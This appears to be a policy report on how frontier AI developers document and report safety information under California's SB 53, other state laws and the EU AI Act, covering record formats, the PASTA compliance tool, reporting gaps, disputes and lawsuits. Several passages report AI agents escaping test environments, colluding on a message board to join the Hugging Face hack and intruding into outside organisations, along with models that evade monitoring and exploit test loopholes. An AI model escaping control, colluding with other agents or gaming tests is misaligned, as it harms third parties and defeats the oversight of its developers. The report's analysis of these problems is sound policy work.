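The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK)'s *Algorithm Management Toolkit (AMT) Reporting Standard* comes closest to recording each fact once. It divides information among system cards, model cards and assessment cards. The cards are in YAML, a plain-text format that people and software can read. One card can include another by reference, so two system cards can draw on the same model card without anyone copying it. A card can also record who generated it, when, and from which source file. An assessment card holds questions and answers, with the author and time of each answer.

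Heron's record would only partly fit this standard. It has fields for the score and the model's owner but none for confidentiality, so the developer would have to use a general label for that. Most fields are optional. A valid model card needs little more than a licence, a name and a link to the model file, and a company that keeps its model secret could not publish the link. MinBZK warns that the standard, now at draft 0.1a14, will change significantly.

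NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which comes from computer security, has separate, linked formats for a list of requirements, an organisation's plan for meeting them and an assessor's findings. A developer could enter each promise in its safety framework as a requirement, and the Illinois auditor could attach her finding to it. OSCAL suits a promise such as "two managers approve every request for access" much better than it suits a test score with a margin of error.

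An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software libraries in a system, with their versions and origins. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, now have fields for models and datasets. Such a list is most useful when a part proves faulty. For example, if a dataset turns out to contain the answers to a test, the developer can find all the models trained on it and flag their scores.

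None of these formats checks whether a set of records satisfies a law. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that attempts this for several laws at once. Many of the commercial products it reviews need a separate questionnaire for each law, and others need access to a finished system. With PASTA, a developer fills in one long model card. The tool splits each law into short passages and discards those irrelevant to the system. A language model then scores each remaining pair of passage and card entry for relevance and possible violation. The user gets a colour-coded map of likely problems, with suggestions for fixing them.

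A check against five policies takes under two minutes and costs about $3. The policies are the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, a Canadian bill that never passed, and privacy and AI laws from California and Colorado. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are not among them.

Yang and colleagues compared PASTA's scores with experts' scores using rank correlation, where 1 means both put the cases in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.76 for relevance and 0.63 for violations. Between 87% and 94% of the tool's scores were within one point of the experts'. In a separate study, 12 practitioners took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the card and found the results easy to act on.

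This is good enough for a first pass but well short of what a company needs before it files. PASTA is weaker at judging violations, which is the harder question, and a single point could separate a clear breach from a doubtful case. It also can't check whether the card's figures are correct. If the card gave Heron's hacking score as 14% when the logs show 41%, PASTA could not detect the error. Its best use in a catalogue is to check every draft for missing items, so that lawyers can spend their time on the ones it flags.

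### When a shared record is wrong

Suppose someone does enter 14% instead of 41%. By the end of May the error has gone out in six deliveries: one to the public, two to the AI Office and one to each of the three states. The damage inside the company may be worse. If its framework calls for extra safeguards at 30%, the company will have released Heron without them.

A shared catalogue makes errors less frequent, but each error affects more documents. If a person mistypes a figure 1% of the time and copies it by hand into four documents, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of them is wrong. If she enters it once in a catalogue that all four documents draw on, the chance is 1%, but an error then makes all four wrong. The average number of wrong documents is the same either way.

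With a shared record, the company loses a warning of errors. When people copy figures by hand, a mistake usually leaves one report in conflict with the others, and an official may notice. Reports from a shared record always agree, even when the record is wrong. Officials should therefore treat four matching reports from one developer as a single piece of evidence.

The best safeguard is to have software copy important figures, such as scores, straight from the test logs instead of having people type them. A second person can then compare the record with the evidence before any report uses it. The company can check thoroughly because there is only one record. If the second person catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of a wrong figure falls from 1% to 0.1%.

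Some evidence should reach the authorities without passing through the catalogue. The EU Code lets outside evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. If evaluators sent their test results the same way, the Office could compare them with the developer's figures. The Illinois auditor could similarly pick a few dozen records at random and trace each one back to the logs.

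When the company finds an error, it should send a correction the same day to everyone who received the wrong figure. Not all of the laws require this, but a company that corrected only the Model Report would knowingly leave a false figure on its website and could no longer rely on the good-faith exception.

A complete catalogue would also lead a thief straight to the company's most dangerous findings. Restricted evidence should stay on separate, better protected systems, with only a reference to it in the catalogue. The head of cyber testing can then confirm that Heron's working attacks exist, and where they are, without giving the system card's writers access to them.

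## What the reports leave out and how reliable they are

An official could receive every report in the catalogue, on time and without copying errors, and still miss something important. Some subjects fall under only one of the four laws, or none. The reports may also be untrue or go unused.

### Subjects that the laws miss

| Subject | Three state laws | EU | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
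| Harm below the catastrophic threshold | Mostly absent | Serious individual cases | New field |
| Models below the compute threshold | Absent | Basic documentation, but no safety reports | Power to designate models |
| Changes made by other companies | Mostly absent | Only very large changes | Short new report |
| Many models acting together | Absent | Partly covered | Joint tests |
| AI's share of the developer's own research | Absent | Partly covered | New field |
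| Reasons for stopping a test | Absent | No specific requirement | New field |

Small frauds that criminals commit with a model's help fall below the states' threshold however many there are, and probably none is serious enough for an incident report in the EU. Developers know a good deal about such cases because they investigate complaints and ban accounts. Large developers could add a table of totals by type of harm to the quarterly summaries they already send to the states. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that a reporting duty can cover more kinds of harm when each report takes little work. They would base the duty on how likely the information is to change officials' understanding of the risk. On that basis, developers would include familiar kinds of fraud in the totals and describe each new kind in its own paragraph.

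An extra field can't help with models below the compute threshold, because their developers have no safety report to add it to. This gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. The last figure is below even the EU's threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, and the states would need a similar power to cover it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* leaves open whether the legislature would accept one.

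A company that modifies another developer's model usually has no duty to report the change. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. California's definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computing power the company itself uses. Removing the safeguards from an openly available model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach either threshold.

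A new one-page report makes sense for any company that sells access to a modified frontier model. It could state which model the company started from, what it changed, whether the original safeguards still work and which tests it repeated. Limiting the duty to these companies would exempt hobbyists.

Models can also become more dangerous in groups. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board that some of them were using before the Hugging Face hack, and 700 joined the attack. If each agent independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping its test environment, a test with ten agents has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is 70%, and it can then tell the others.

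The EU Code lists collusion between AI systems among the tendencies signatories should consider, but a developer can't easily test how its agents would behave alongside a competitor's unreleased ones. The AI Office or the network of government AI institutes would have to organise joint tests. Meanwhile, developers could report the largest number of agents they tested together in their evaluation reports.

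The EU's Model Report must describe how a company uses a model to develop other models, but the states don't require developers to report how much of their research AI does. Ziosi and colleagues want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A single percentage would be a poor guide to how close a company is to full automation. If coding takes up 30% of a research team's time and AI removes 90% of that work, the company could truthfully report that AI does 90% of its coding, but its research as a whole would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

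The quarterly summary should therefore have a field for the estimated speed-up and the method behind the estimate. Every large developer should have to fill it in, even if it has not carried out a risk assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered only by an assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

The easiest gap to fill would be the reason testers stopped a test, which would take one line in the evaluation report. Suppose testers spend three weeks trying to draw out a model's full hacking ability, and its score rises from 30% to 38% and then to 45%. If they stop there because the release date has arrived, the true figure is probably higher. Readers could trust the 45% more if the score had stayed there for a month.

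### A public list of judgement calls

Deciding when to stop a test is partly a technical matter and partly a judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety claims rest on dozens of such judgements, which developers need not disclose as judgements. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where they arise. Developers would record what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office would not prescribe these decisions, but it could compare them across companies and challenge outliers.

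Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35. OpenAI's method gives a score of 75%. Counting refusals as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 62%. If a company's limit is 50%, whether the model needs more safeguards depends on the method. OpenAI chose the cautious method and disclosed it, but a competitor could choose differently and make an identical model look much safer.

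Her other two examples are harder to report on a standard form. OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment instead. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. In both cases, outsiders would want to know what the company weighed against the risk, but its lawyers would want to disclose as little of that as possible.

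One objection to the taxonomy is that the EU Code already requires companies to justify treating a risk as acceptable. Martino Lena replies that this requirement is general and lets companies decide which choices to explain and in how much detail. The refusal example supports her reply because a company could write a long justification of its 50% limit without mentioning how it counted refusals.

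Boilerplate answers are a more serious problem. A developer asked for the principle behind each of 60 decisions could write "we balanced safety and usefulness" 60 times. The Office would have no agreed standard for deciding which answers were wrong, so it might identify an outlier but have no grounds to act. A fixed list of decisions will also miss those that arise only with new kinds of models, and companies may treat anything missing from the list as unimportant.

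These objections apply more to a long list of questions than to a short one. The Office could begin with about ten questions about choices that change a reported result, such as how testers counted refusals, why they stopped testing, and whether they discarded any runs. Developers could answer most of these in the evaluation report. Broader questions about corporate motives are better suited to interviews, where an official can follow up on a vague answer.

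### Disputes over promises and deadlines

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models at that level, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

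OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. It also said the model had shown no such autonomy in tests, although OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

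The clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If a company explains what its promise means only on the day it might have broken it, the public has no chance to object beforehand. If the new reading materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the change and justify it. But an ambiguous promise makes a poor test case, because a court may accept any reasonable reading of it.

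Disputes over when developers should publish these reports began before any law set a deadline. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its international safety commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer that released a model before publishing its report would have to argue that it had given people access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That would be hard to argue if the public was using the model for ordinary work.

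### Enforcement in California

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, the company missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).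 He added that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

California may have sued under the Unfair Competition Law because of SB 53's limits. State officials had already decided that the hack was not a reportable incident, and SB 53's rule on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices of any kind, but its penalties are much smaller. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. A court might count each misleading statement as a separate violation, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged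 violations.

The complaint also contains the best available evidence on how much goes unreported. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. Few of the others would have met SB 53's definition of an incident, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of them. Bonta alleges that even during the investigation, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

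On 12 November, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on incidents that emerged after the Hugging Face hack.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission is also investigating, though not yet formally. In October 2026, its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and to Anthropic about its models' intrusions into three outside organisations. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its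 questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

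The same uncertainty affects what companies report. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack but did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. It has not said whether it reported the Australian Medicare breach to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Institute attributes this at least partly to doubt about what the duty to report covers. A ruling on the research exemption would therefore help officials judge whether a company's silence means that no incident occurred.

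### Form and safety

Many critics doubt that better-enforced reports would make models safer. The Reason Foundation fears that the quarterly summaries, due even when nothing has changed, will become a formality that makes important findings harder to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework and does not itself require a company to reduce a severe risk it finds in a model already on sale.

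*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which introduced the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, drew a similar lesson from the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, so the report concluded that transparency also needs independent verification.

Evidence from drinking water reports in the United States is mixed. Since the late 1990s, water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of the legal limits. Larger suppliers must mail the report, while smaller ones may have less direct options. In a 2008 study, the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference to estimate how the mailing requirement affected violations at 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail the report reduced their total violations by 30% to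 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

This is a large effect for a duty that mainly involved telling people about test results. But a year later, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe published a study of the same state that found suppliers gaming one of the tests. The rule on coliform bacteria, a sign of possible contamination, allowed larger suppliers to have positive results in up to 5% of a month's samples. A supplier with three positive results in 40 samples was over the limit, at 7.5%. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, it had three in 60, or exactly 5%, and complied even though the water was no cleaner. They found evidence of such oversampling in monthly data from more than 500 suppliers, and estimated that suppliers would otherwise have recorded significantly more violations. Some of the improvement in the first study could therefore have come from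 extra sampling.

Reports can also fail to reach the people who need them, or reach them with errors. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office examined audits of 14 states and estimated that the states had failed to report, or had misreported, 26% of health violations to the federal regulator. It estimated the figure at 84% for failures to carry out required tests.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, and most of the differences support the critics. The government sets the limits for contaminants, whereas AI developers choose their own thresholds and can loosen them. An AI developer can also rerun a test until it gets a convenient score, so a record of every run and the reason for stopping would be very useful. Most importantly, the Massachusetts result depended on mailing reports to customers, but nobody outside government will see the most informative AI filings.

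Few government officials will see these reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use reports, although these may contain the information most relevant to national security, a federal responsibility. They note that the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with authorities outside the EU under suitable agreements. California's legislators will receive a yearly summary of incidents, but the state must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack.

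Defenders of the laws reply that a company is liable for what it files, even if hardly anyone reads it. Brookings, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". But without that requirement, his group's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have harmed only OpenAI's reputation.

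California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this reply, because part of the case is based on the company's public statements about its monitoring and test environments. It also shows that general consumer law can already punish misleading statements. SB 53 adds a duty to make statements on particular subjects, a much larger maximum penalty, and liability for breaking the framework even if nobody was misled.

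Liability works best against companies that know their claims are false. It does much less about honest mistakes, which the good-faith exception protects and which may be becoming more common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities can go undetected before release.
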